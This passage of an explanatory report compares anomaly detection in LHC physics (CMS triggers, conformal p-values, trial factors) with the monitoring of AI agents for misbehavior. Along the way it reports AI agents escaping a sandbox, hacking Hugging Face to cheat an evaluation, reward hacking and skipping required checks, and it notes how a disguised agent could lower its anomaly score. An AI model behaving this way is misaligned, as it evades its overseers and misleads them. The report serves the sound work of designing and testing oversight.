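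Four of the five clear cases concerned Chinese government positions in Qwen, and the fifth concerned American exceptionalism in Llama. The researchers tested each feature by strengthening it and checking whether the model's answers changed as expected. They also trained the crosscoder three times from different random starting points. A broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but the other four features each appeared in only two, so someone who trained a crosscoder once could easily miss a real difference.

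Previous research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences of this kind. But when they compared GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, with a version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature they had not known about, which controlled whether the OpenAI model refused requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing to reproduce copyrighted works but usually made up the text.

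## When does a difference between groups mean nothing?

If the background differs between two groups, a comparison will show a difference even when there is no signal. With enough data, that difference will look far too large to be chance. Any error in the background estimate directly affects the significance that physicists calculate.

### How a classifier creates a false bump

In CWoLa Hunting and similar searches, a classifier can recognize background events from the mass window if its input features vary with mass. When physicists then keep only the highest-scoring events, they keep a larger share of the background inside the window than outside it. The surviving events form a bump there even if no new particle exists.

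Suppose a window contains 10,000 background events, and a cut keeps 1 percent of the background in the sidebands but 1.3 percent in the window. Physicists would expect 100 events and find 130, a three-sigma excess. With 100 times as much data, they would expect 10,000 and find 13,000, a 30-sigma excess. Chance fluctuations shrink relative to the total as data accumulate, but the error from the cut stays at 30 percent, so more data makes the false excess more convincing.

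Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give an extreme example from the LHC Olympics development data. They trained a simple classifier on four jet features to tell events in a mass window from events in its sidebands. They used about 380,000 sideband events to set a threshold that five percent of the background should pass, then applied it to 62,000 events from the window. About 3,100 should have passed, but the actual number was 46 sigma higher.

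The window did contain 377 signal events, but they could explain only about 3 sigma. Nearly all of the remaining significance came from background events, 8.7 percent of which passed instead of 5 percent. The cause was a small shift in the background's average score, from 0.283 in the sidebands to 0.292 in the window. The rate stayed at 8.7 percent whether the researchers used 100 sideband events or all 380,000.

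Araz and Spannowsky also scanned five windows without assuming where the signal was, retraining the classifier each time. A standard calculation gave about 11 sigma in the window with the signal, where a perfect background estimate would have given about 3. It also gave about 5 sigma in two windows with almost no signal. They deliberately chose a method prone to this problem, so most searches should have smaller errors. But in a real search, no one would know the size of the error without measuring it.

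### Breaking the link with mass

Leaving out features that obviously vary with mass may not be enough, because a neural network can infer mass by combining several features that each seem harmless. For its versions of CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train, CMS therefore also divided the jets into 20 momentum ranges and weighted the window's jets during training so that their momentum distribution matched that of the sidebands. If a range held 10 percent of the window's jets but 5 percent of the sidebands', each window jet in that range would count half as much.

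The classifier then gained little from learning to recognize momentum. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* reports that, on simulated background, CWoLa Hunting without the weights strongly distorted the mass distribution of the events it selected. With the weights, the distribution fell smoothly.

Another remedy is to let the threshold vary with mass, as CMS did for its variational autoencoder. Quantile regression learns this threshold from the data. To keep the highest-scoring 10 percent of events, physicists train a small network that takes a mass and returns the score that 10 percent of events at that mass should exceed. The usual training penalty grows with the distance between each event's score and the threshold, and grows nine times as fast for scores above the threshold as for scores below. The total penalty is smallest when nine times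 as many events lie below the threshold as above it, which leaves 10 percent above.

A threshold that followed the data too closely would also remove a real signal, because it would rise wherever signal events raised the scores. CMS therefore split the data into four parts and trained a network on each. For each event, it set the threshold by averaging the outputs of the three networks not trained on it. It then smoothed the average with a cubic curve, which cannot bend sharply enough to follow a narrow peak.

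By analogy, an agent monitor could use a threshold that varies with run length. Trajectory Guard reconstructed long trajectories less accurately than short ones, so a fixed threshold may flag long runs just for being long.

### Conformal p-values

An anomaly score of 17 means little until someone knows how often ordinary events score that high. Araz and Spannowsky convert scores into p-values by comparing each new event with n reference events from the background:

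p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 reference events score at least as high as the new one, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The extra 1 in the top and bottom counts the new event itself, so p can never be zero.

This is called a conformal p-value. It works for any distribution of scores, but it requires the new event and the reference events to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. A new background event is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It has a five percent chance of being in the top 50 of 1,000, so p is 0.05 or less for five percent of background events, or slightly fewer if some scores are tied.

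Independent events from the same distribution are exchangeable, but events from a mass window and its sidebands are not exchangeable if their background scores are distributed differently. That is why 8.7 percent of background events in the earlier example got p-values of 0.05 or less. Physicists can check for this problem by calculating p-values for events they know to be background. The values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Araz and Spannowsky could run this check because simulated events have labels. In a real search, physicists would need a sample they trusted to be background.

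With n reference events, the smallest possible p-value for a single event is 1/(n + 1), so reaching five sigma (about 1 in 3.5 million) requires about 3.5 million reference events. A count of many events can reach five sigma with far fewer reference events, because each event only has to be somewhat unusual.

If the groups differ in a known way, a weighted version can correct for it:

p = (w* + total weight of reference events scoring at least as high) / (w* + total weight of all reference events)

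The weight of an event is its density in the group being tested divided by its density in the reference group, and w* is the weight of the new event. Reference events that are typical of the tested group therefore count more. If every weight is 1, this becomes the original formula.

Araz and Spannowsky estimated the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish window events from sideband events by their anomaly scores alone. The share of background events that passed returned to 5.0 percent. In the window, 3,116 events passed, compared with an expected 3,103, so the excess fell from 46 sigma to 0.2.

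This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the weights came from data that included the signal. If the second classifier had learned the density ratio perfectly, the weighted sidebands would have matched the window exactly, including the signal, so the count could not have shown an excess.

The researchers found that correcting with the weights reduced detection power. When one percent of the window's events were signal, the correction raised the median p-value of a signal event from 0.049 to 0.087. When five percent were signal, it rose from 0.048 to 0.105. So about half of the signal events passed the five percent threshold before the correction, and fewer than half did afterward. The correction also roughly doubles the number of reference events needed to reach a given p-value.

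The method could still find a stronger signal. When signal made up 1.3 percent of the window and very little had leaked into the neighboring windows, the search reached 7.4 sigma after allowing for the five windows searched. With more leakage, this fell to 4.9 sigma. Signal among the reference events makes new signal events look less unusual, so the search misses more of them. The leakage doesn't cause extra false alarms as long as the leaked events have high scores.

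Physicists can also compare each event only with reference events of similar mass. In an artificial example with six mass ranges, a single reference group shared by all the ranges gave the right false-alarm rate overall, but the average p-value of background events was 0.66 in the lowest range and 0.33 in the highest, when it should have been 0.5 in both. Using a separate reference group for each range fixed this, though every range then needs enough reference events. Physicists must also choose the ranges before they see the scores.

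### When agents do different work

Two groups of agent runs may differ in their tasks, tools, users, prompts or model version, and any of these can play the role of mass by changing what the agents do. Statisticians call this confounding.

Suppose agents submit a form in 10 percent of web tasks and never in coding tasks. An old model and its replacement each completed 10,000 runs, but web tasks made up 20 percent of the old model's runs and 50 percent of the new model's. The old model submitted 200 forms and the new one 500. If the runs are independent, the difference is about 11 sigma, even though the models behave identically on the same kind of task.

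Prompts can have a large effect too. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks and varied the information in the prompt, the size of the model, the time limit and other settings. Of these settings, the information in the prompt had the largest effect on scores. About 54 percent of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

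The software that connects a model to its tools, called a harness or scaffold, also affects results, though estimates of how much vary. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), the choice of model explained an average of 57.5 percent of the variation in outcomes on medical tasks, and the choice of harness only 12.4 percent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how well rankings of agents would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. Rankings of model–harness combinations scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models do better in one harness than in another.

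Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks had tried only two or three harnesses. Someone who compares two models in a single harness therefore can't tell whether a difference would persist in another, no matter how many runs they collect. These studies measured task success, so they are only indirect evidence about misbehavior.

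Ordinary behavior also changes from one generation of models to the next. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models state their plans more often and use cooperative language, such as "we" and "please", much less. The correlation between cooperative language and release date was −0.68. A monitor that learned its background from older models might flag a new one just for saying "we" and "please" less often.

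### Comparing like with like

The most direct remedy is to give both groups the same work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends running at least two models in each of two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules. The model is the more likely cause if a behavior appears with only one model but in both harnesses, and the harness is the more likely cause if the behavior appears with both models but in only one harness.

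Existing logs sometimes contain matched runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 cases, the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task, so neither the model nor the task could explain the difference in outcome. Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, then scored each run from 0 to 1 on how closely its tools matched the list. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average.

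Lee assumes that only the model's random choices differed between runs, and concludes that straying from the usual tools causes failure. But a temporary fault in a tool could cause the model both to stray and to fail, and matching removes only the differences that someone has thought to match.

Comparing groups only on the same tasks reduces the amount of usable data. *Divergent Paths* (2026) first compared three models on different sets of tasks, then repeated the comparison using only tasks for which all three had enough successful and failed runs. The overall pattern did not change, but with only 12 tasks, a single task could shift an average by several percentage points.

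When matching would discard too many runs, researchers can reweight the runs instead, much as CMS reweighted its jets. In the example with the forms, web tasks made up 20 percent of the old model's runs and 50 percent of the new one's. Each of the old model's web runs should count 2.5 times, and each of its coding runs 0.625 times. The old model's weighted total is then 500 forms, the same as the new model's.

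Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. A common formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted runs is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 6,400, so reweighting the old model's 10,000 runs adds about as much noise as losing a third of them. If the old model had never done a web task, no weights could have fixed the comparison.

Zhao and colleagues made a similar adjustment with a statistical model that treats each measured behavior as the sum of an overall average, a task effect, a harness effect, a model effect and random variation. After estimating these, they subtracted the task and harness effects. They excluded any harness that had run only one model, because its effect could not be separated from that model's. Of the 318 behaviors they measured, only 79 were stable, consistent across tasks and clearly different between models.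 Many differences in a raw comparison may therefore reveal little about the models.

These adjustments should use only facts settled before the run began, such as the task and the available tools. OpenAI's model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. Comparing that run only with other hour-long runs could make it look normal, because the misbehavior was part of why it ran so long. Weights that come from the anomaly score, like those in the physics example, carry the same risk.

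### Why 5,000 runs can count as 460

Most simple significance calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. For example, an agent may fail a hard task every time, or exploit a loophole in a task every time. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks.

If there are N runs in total, with m runs of each task, they carry about as much information about agents' behavior on tasks in general as

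N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With 50 tasks, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so 5,000 runs are worth about 460. An apparent five-sigma difference between two such groups, each with its own tasks, is really about 1.5 sigma. Even with unlimited runs of the same 50 tasks, the total could never be worth more than 500.

Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) usually ran each question 64 times and measured how consistently agents answered correctly. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding facts in several documents. A particular kind of misbehavior could have a different correlation.

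The table shows how many independent runs 5,000 runs are worth.

| Within-task correlation | 50 tasks, 100 runs each | 500 tasks, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 459 | 2,632 |
| 0.3 | 163 | 1,351 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 909 |
| 0.77 | 65 | 631 |

Adding tasks therefore usually helps more than repeating them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why with a formula for the variance of an average success rate, where M is the number of tasks and r is the number of runs per task:

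variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / r) / M

Adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part of the uncertainty, while adding tasks also reduces the between-task part. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025. The correct calculation gave 0.073, almost three times as much.

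Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling. They repeatedly draw whole tasks at random from the data, with all their runs, and see how much the result varies. *WorkWorlds* (2026) did this 10,000 times for a test of agents in a simulated company, but warned that the resulting ranges could be inaccurate because there were only eight tasks. Resampling also cannot show how agents would behave on kinds of tasks missing from the data.

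Runs can also be correlated because they share a user, a broken tool or a codebase. Many of the shared errors in Dar's study came from one codebase. Individual actions are even less independent than runs. The 163 git-history commands that Hodoscope found on Commit0 probably came from at most 16 tasks, so they are much weaker evidence of a general habit than 163 separate cases would be.

This also matters for conformal p-values. Even a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts may have too few suitable reference runs for a five-sigma result. If the reference group contains 100 runs of each of 50 tasks, a run of a new task is not exchangeable with them, because runs of the same task resemble each other. Picking one run at random from each task would solve this if the new task came from the same mix of work, but it would leave only 50 reference runs, making the smallest possible p-value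 1/51, or about 0.02. Araz and Spannowsky tested conformal p-values on simulated collisions, so the case for using them on agents rests on analogy.

### Comparing two groups that should match

A simple way to check a comparison is to run it on two groups that should not differ. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes such a check, in which the same coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. The difference of 1.2 percentage points was within the normal variation, which the researchers estimated at 1.4 points.

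Here, treating the runs as independent would have overstated the uncertainty, giving a standard error of 1.75 points for a single session when the variation within tasks implied only 1.01. The agent failed 83 of the tasks in all eight attempts and solved 10 every time, so those tasks added almost no variation between sessions. When attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, it is harder to generalize to new tasks but easier to compare two groups on the same tasks. Researchers therefore need to decide which of these they are trying to do before they calculate a significance.

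For a monitor, the two groups could be one model's runs from two weeks in which nobody changed the model, its tools or its instructions. The differences the monitor ranks highly would show what it reports when there is probably nothing new to find. This is a harder test than splitting the runs at random, which would give both halves nearly the same mix of users and tasks. Two real weeks also differ in ordinary ways that can mislead a monitor, such as a large customer starting a new project.

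## What should be kept when only a fraction can be examined?

The methods described so far all start from data that somebody has kept. CMS keeps about one event in 40,000, and a company whose agents complete a million runs a day can have people read only a few hundred. Any later analysis can therefore find only what is in the data that an early, hurried selection kept.

### How a trigger spends its budget

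Protons circle the LHC in bunches, and two bunches cross at the center of the CMS detector 40 million times a second. Each crossing produces dozens of collisions, which the detector records together, so an "event" for a trigger is one crossing.

*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes how the trigger reduces this flow in two stages. Custom electronics first choose about 100,000 events a second using coarse readings from part of the detector, with about four microseconds for each choice. A large group of computers then reconstructs those events in more detail and keeps about 1,000 a second. Events that aren't recorded are lost permanently, the physicist Javier Duarte told the magazine Symmetry for *Physics beyond the imaginable*.

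Each stage can pass on only a limited number of events per second, called its rate budget. The hardware stage at CMS has 141 purpose-built rules that share its budget, and it keeps any event that at least one rule accepts. A rule that accepts too many events needs a stricter threshold. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025), in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, point out that the more general rules therefore need high momentum thresholds, which make them poor at catching new physics that produces low-energy particles.

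Prescaling leaves room for other events by keeping only a fixed fraction of those that pass a rule, such as one in 1,000. If 50 events are kept, physicists can estimate that about 50,000 passed, give or take 14 percent. This works well for common events that they only need to count, but at this rate a rare event would be lost 999 times out of 1,000.

Another option is scouting, which saves a reduced record of each event. If the reduced record takes a hundredth of the space, the same storage holds 100 times as many events. But when an event looks odd, nobody can go back to its full detector data.

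CMS also records some crossings at random, whatever they contain. Nearly all of these zero-bias events are uninteresting, but they provide a sample of ordinary collisions that no selection rule has biased. Physicists can use it to train anomaly detectors, set thresholds and measure what the selection rules discard.

### How AXOL1TL and CICADA score an event

CMS has added two anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to the hardware stage. Both came from autoencoders, the networks that compress data and try to restore it. AXOL1TL works from a list of particles and jets that the trigger has already identified:

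1. The input is the momentum and direction of up to ten jets, four electrons or photons, and four muons, plus the missing momentum that suggests an invisible particle.
2. An encoder compresses these numbers into eight bell curves, each with a mean μ and a variance.
3. The anomaly score is the sum of the eight squared means.
4. The trigger selects the event if its score is above a threshold.

Training pulls the means of ordinary events toward zero, so a large mean suggests the event is unusual. An event whose eight means are all 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with two means of 3 scores at least 18. Since the score uses only the means, CMS could leave the decoder, the other half of the autoencoder, off the chip.

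CICADA works from an earlier and cruder picture of the event, before the trigger has identified any particles:

1. The input is the energy in each of 252 patches of the detector, arranged in an 18-by-14 grid like the pixels of an image.
2. A large autoencoder with about 300,000 adjustable numbers restores the grid. Its score is the squared error averaged over the patches.
3. That network is too large for the trigger's chips, so physicists train a "student" network with about 10,000 adjustable numbers to predict the score directly from the grid.
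4. The trigger applies a threshold to the student's prediction.

The student has to learn to predict high scores, but zero-bias data contain few high-scoring events, so physicists add some that they know score highly. For a version trained on public data, Gerlach and colleagues added simulated pairs of top quarks. This makes the method depend slightly on a signal model again, because the student may predict high scores more accurately for events that resemble the added ones.

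Otherwise, the training needs no labels. Gandrakota reports that both detectors were trained on half of a 2023 zero-bias sample, with the other half kept for testing. According to Symmetry, AXOL1TL was trained on 10 million randomly recorded collisions.

A new event arrives every 25 nanoseconds, but the networks take 50 to 80 nanoseconds to score one. They keep up because their chips process several events at once, each at a different stage. Physicists round the numbers inside the networks so that the arithmetic takes fewer circuits. Gerlach and colleagues tested a newer way of rounding that cut a student network's estimated running time from 100 to 50 nanoseconds and its use of one kind of circuit by 84 percent, with similar detection performance. CMS could use the freed circuits to give CICADA a finer grid.

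The scores have no natural cutoff, so physicists set the threshold according to how many events they can keep. If they can keep 1,000 events a second out of 40 million, they use zero-bias data, a random sample of events, to find the score that one event in 40,000 exceeds. A sample of 10 million events would contain about 250 above that score, enough to predict the rate to within about six percent.

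AXOL1TL ran at five thresholds, from very loose to very tight. Events that passed the middle threshold went to scouting, and CMS fully recorded those that passed the tightest. Before this, the team tested AXOL1TL on a copy of the trigger that received live data but could not cause CMS to record anything. This showed, without putting real data at risk, how many events AXOL1TL would select.

### What the triggers recorded in 2024

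*Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports that the two detectors selected more than four billion events in 2024. Almost 740 million of these, about 18 percent, were events that no other rule in the hardware stage selected.

A high share of unique events does not by itself show that a trigger is good. The ordinary rules accept roughly 0.25 percent of all events, so more than 99 percent of events selected at random would also be unique.

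There is better evidence that the scores reflect something physical. When CMS plotted the masses of muon pairs in the events AXOL1TL selected, two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, appeared as peaks, though the network had been given no information about either. Compared with zero-bias data, the selection favored the heavier, rarer Z boson over the J/ψ. Gandrakota also estimates that adding AXOL1TL, at 1,000 events a second, to the rest of the hardware trigger would improve efficiency for one exotic decay of the Higgs boson by 46 percent.

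Both anomaly triggers tend to select events with many particles, high total momentum and a lot of missing momentum, which the ordinary rules usually keep anyway. One ordinary rule takes every event whose jets have a total momentum above a certain value, so the anomaly triggers can add new events only below that value. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that the choices of training data, inputs and network each introduce some bias.

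Part of the bias probably comes from using squared errors. If CICADA's autoencoder is wrong by ten percent on a patch with 10 units of energy, the squared error is 1. The same ten percent error on a patch with 100 units gives a squared error of 100, so energetic events can score highly even when the network reconstructs them equally well in relative terms.

The scores also drift when the number of collisions per crossing changes or the detector responds differently, and a trigger that selects only the extreme tail is very sensitive to this. If scores followed a bell curve, raising them all by a fifth of a standard deviation would more than double the number above a one-in-40,000 threshold. CMS therefore has to monitor the rates continuously and retrain the networks from time to time. Having a range of thresholds with known rates also helped guard against drift.

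CMS updated AXOL1TL in 2025. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the fifth version first converts the inputs into features trained to be informative and non-redundant. It also scores events by the squared reconstruction error instead of the squared means. At the same total rate, it selected a larger share of most of the simulated signals than the fourth version did.

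ATLAS has started more cautiously with its anomaly trigger, GELATO. The hardware stage selects one event a second, against a target of 500, and the software stage selects one every ten seconds, against a target of ten a second.

### A staged review for agents

A similar design for agents would score every run with a method that takes little compute, have a language-model judge read the most suspicious runs in full, and send the worst of those to people. The same people would also read some runs chosen at random, regardless of score. Companies already use staged review, and OpenAI's monitoring is one example. This report's case for adding a fixed random sample, as CMS does, rests on analogy and ordinary sampling statistics.

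Suppose a company has a million runs a day and its reviewers can read 500. The low-compute detector passes one percent, or 10,000 runs, to the judge. The judge sends 400 of those to the reviewers, who also get 100 runs chosen at random. The reviewers shouldn't know which runs are random, or they may read those less carefully.

If a failure occurs in one run in 100,000, a system with a million runs a day will have about ten cases daily. A detector that catches 60 percent of them and a judge that recognizes 80 percent of those it reads would together find about five. A perfect judge would raise this only to six, because the judge never reads the four cases the detector missed. The detector therefore needs at least as much testing as the judge, even though its job is simpler.

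Monitoring may not always need a lightweight first stage to limit computation. In Advani's tests, a language-model judge took about 600 milliseconds per trajectory, so seven copies running continuously could process a million short trajectories a day. But agents can work for hours or weeks, and judging those trajectories takes far more computation, especially if the judge has to keep up with the agent as it works.

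A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could serve as the first stage. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect it efficiently in real time. But these probes look for a failure described in advance, so they correspond to one of the trigger's 141 ordinary rules rather than to AXOL1TL.

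Users' reactions are another possible signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown misbehavior from how users respond. This method doesn't require a description of the failure, but a user has to notice that something is wrong, and an agent that has been working alone for six hours may have had no response from anyone.

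When a company runs several monitors, it can count the cases that only one of them catches, as CMS did with its unique events. It should count only cases that reviewers have confirmed, since a monitor that flags runs at random would have many unique flags. Suppose monitor A finds 40 real cases and monitor B finds 30, with 20 in common. Dropping A would lose 20 cases, and dropping B would lose 10.

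The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both monitors missed. B found half of A's cases, so if the two work independently, B found about half of all cases. Since B found 30, the total would be about 60. Together they found 50, leaving about 10 missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. But two monitors built from similar language models probably miss many of the same cases, which would make the true number missed higher.

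### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers read 100 random runs a day for 30 days and find no misbehavior in any of the 3,000. If a share r of all runs contains misbehavior, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which is five percent when r is about 0.1 percent. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contained misbehavior. Dividing 3 by the number of runs read gives about the same limit.

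But with a million runs a day, 0.1 percent is still 1,000 bad runs. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of runs reviewers read.

| Random runs read per day | Upper limit after 30 days without a case | Bad runs per day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These limits assume that reviewers recognize every bad run they read. If they recognize only half, the limits double. The limits hold even if many runs resemble each other, because the company picks the sample at random from all the month's runs. But they apply only to that month, and a new model or customer could change the rate the next day.

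A random sample is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, reviewers who read 100 randomly chosen runs a day would wait almost three years, on average, to see the first case. A random sample is much better for finding common failures that the monitors don't score as suspicious. If an agent quietly skipped a required check in 0.5 percent of runs, the same reviewers would see a case about every two days.

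Random selection is also hard to evade. An agent that disguises its actions may lower its anomaly score but cannot change its chance of being randomly sampled, though the disguise could still fool the reviewer.

The company can learn more from the same 100 runs by sampling different kinds of runs at different rates, much as physicists use different prescales. Suppose 10,000 of the daily runs can spend money or delete data. An even sample of all runs would include about one of these a day, or 30 a month. If none of those 30 were bad, there could still be up to about 950 bad ones a day. If reviewers instead read 50 of these runs each day and again find no bad ones, that limit falls to about 20 a day, but the limit for the other 990,000 runs doubles to 0.2 percent. To estimate an overall rate afterward, the company must weight each run by the inverse of its chance of being sampled.

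### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI described a monitoring system for its internal coding agents in March 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. It read the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and sent suspicious cases to people. It reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest alert level.

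This was very different from a trigger because a costly judge evaluated almost all traffic. Less than 0.1 percent, mainly from unusual or local setups, was not covered. But unusual setups seem a likely place for unusual behavior, and 0.1 percent of 30 million trajectories would be 30,000, far more than the number of alerts.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and a failure that looks routine to both them and the monitor would go unreported and unflagged. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. A random sample could put only a loose limit on that number.

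By August, OpenAI had introduced a design much closer to a trigger. It made the changes after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases, and high-priority alerts go straight to security and research staff. OpenAI estimates the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models.

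OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four layers before a human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

| | CMS trigger | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, August–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Electronics score every event | A language model reads nearly every session | Probes check every token |
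| Next stage | Computers reconstruct selected events | People review flagged sessions | Automated reviewers and investigators, then people |
| Time limit | About four microseconds for the first stage | 30 minutes after the session ends | 30 minutes to disprove a high-priority alert |

The August investigators look for data theft, unauthorized access, destructive behavior and attempts to get around safeguards. These categories are broad, but they describe failures in advance. Mechanistic anomaly detection is closer to AXOL1TL because it scores how unusual the model's internal activity is, though researchers have tested it mostly on planted quirks and backdoors.

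OpenAI also lists checks on the monitoring system, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (in which people try to defeat the system) and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks cover failures that somebody has already thought of, but the audits could serve as a zero-bias sample if reviewers choose sessions without regard to the monitor's scores.

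### Recording and intervening

When a trigger drops an interesting event, physicists lose the data, but no other harm follows. Agent logs are mostly text, so companies can often store all of them and search them again when they learn of a new kind of failure, as Anthropic did with 481 million transcripts. However, storing the logs does not undo any harm the agent has already done.

OpenAI's March system reviewed sessions after they had ended, so it could uncover harmful actions but not stop them. In July, the company described a monitor for long-running models that can pause a session. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

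Under the August rules, staff have to pause any activity that triggers a high-priority alert unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That might be fast enough to stop a model that spends an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, but not one that deletes a database in a second. Only a check before the action could prevent the deletion. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards separately from monitoring.

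A monitor that blocks actions needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that only marks runs for later reading. If a monitor wrongly stops one action in 1,000, and a run contains 200 actions, it will interrupt about 18 percent of good runs. To interrupt only one good run in 1,000, it could wrongly stop only five actions in a million.

A company could use several thresholds, as CMS does. It could keep every log, send moderately suspicious runs to a judge, and stop only the most alarming actions. But it should also consider an action's stakes and reversibility, as in Partnership on AI's framework, and not just how unusual the action is. An agent that routinely deletes files, for example, may look normal even when it deletes the wrong ones.

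Privacy can also limit what a company stores or lets people read. OpenAI's March system sent reviewers only conversations that looked problematic, which the company argued would limit how much people had to read. Adding a random sample increases that reading, because most of the conversations in it are innocent.

Physicists also need more data than agent reviewers do to reach a conclusion. Particle physicists draw conclusions only from large samples, as the CMS Collaboration notes, so even 740 million unusual events are only a starting point. With agents, one confirmed case can be enough to justify a fix, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which was a single form.

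Counts from flagged runs are a misleading basis for estimating how common a failure is. If 300 of 400 flagged runs used a web browser, browsing may be risky, or the detector may give high scores to any run with a browser. Similarly, in physics, a trigger that favors certain masses can create a false bump in the data. Gandrakota checked the masses of pairs of jets, muons and photons in the events AXOL1TL selected and found no sign of such a bump. For agents, reviewers could compare the flagged runs with the random sample, which shows how common browser use is overall.

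## How much does a surprise shrink when many places were searched?

Suppose a physicist checks one mass and finds an excess that background alone would produce once in 100 tries. If the physicist had checked 100 separate masses, background alone would produce at least one excess that large 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1 percent is the local p-value, for a single place chosen in advance, and the 63 percent is the global p-value, for the whole search. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, which is 63 here.

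### Where the five-sigma custom came from

Grosso and colleagues trace the five-sigma threshold to a survey that the physicist Rosenfeld published in 1968. Physicists then looked for new particles as bumps in plots of mass, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, background alone should produce about 135 three-sigma bumps and three four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. These chance bumps were enough to explain the many claimed particles that nobody could confirm. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma, and told experimenters that a smaller bump was "only a call for a repeat of the experiment".

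People also see bumps that aren't there. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) shows readers a plot and asks how many peaks it contains. There are none, because the data are random and flat. In Rosenfeld's time, a program called GAME hid a physicist's real plot among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first physicist to try it picked two of the simulated plots as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

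The threshold also protects against errors in the background estimate. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) points out that if physicists have underestimated their uncertainty by a factor of several, a three-sigma effect may not be significant. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) argues against using one threshold for searches that differ so much in their trial factors, possible errors and the plausibility of the effect they seek. It suggests setting different thresholds for different kinds of search, or simply reporting the local and global p-values.

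### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more photon pairs than expected at a combined mass near 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. Theorists wrote roughly 500 papers on the excess over the next eight months.

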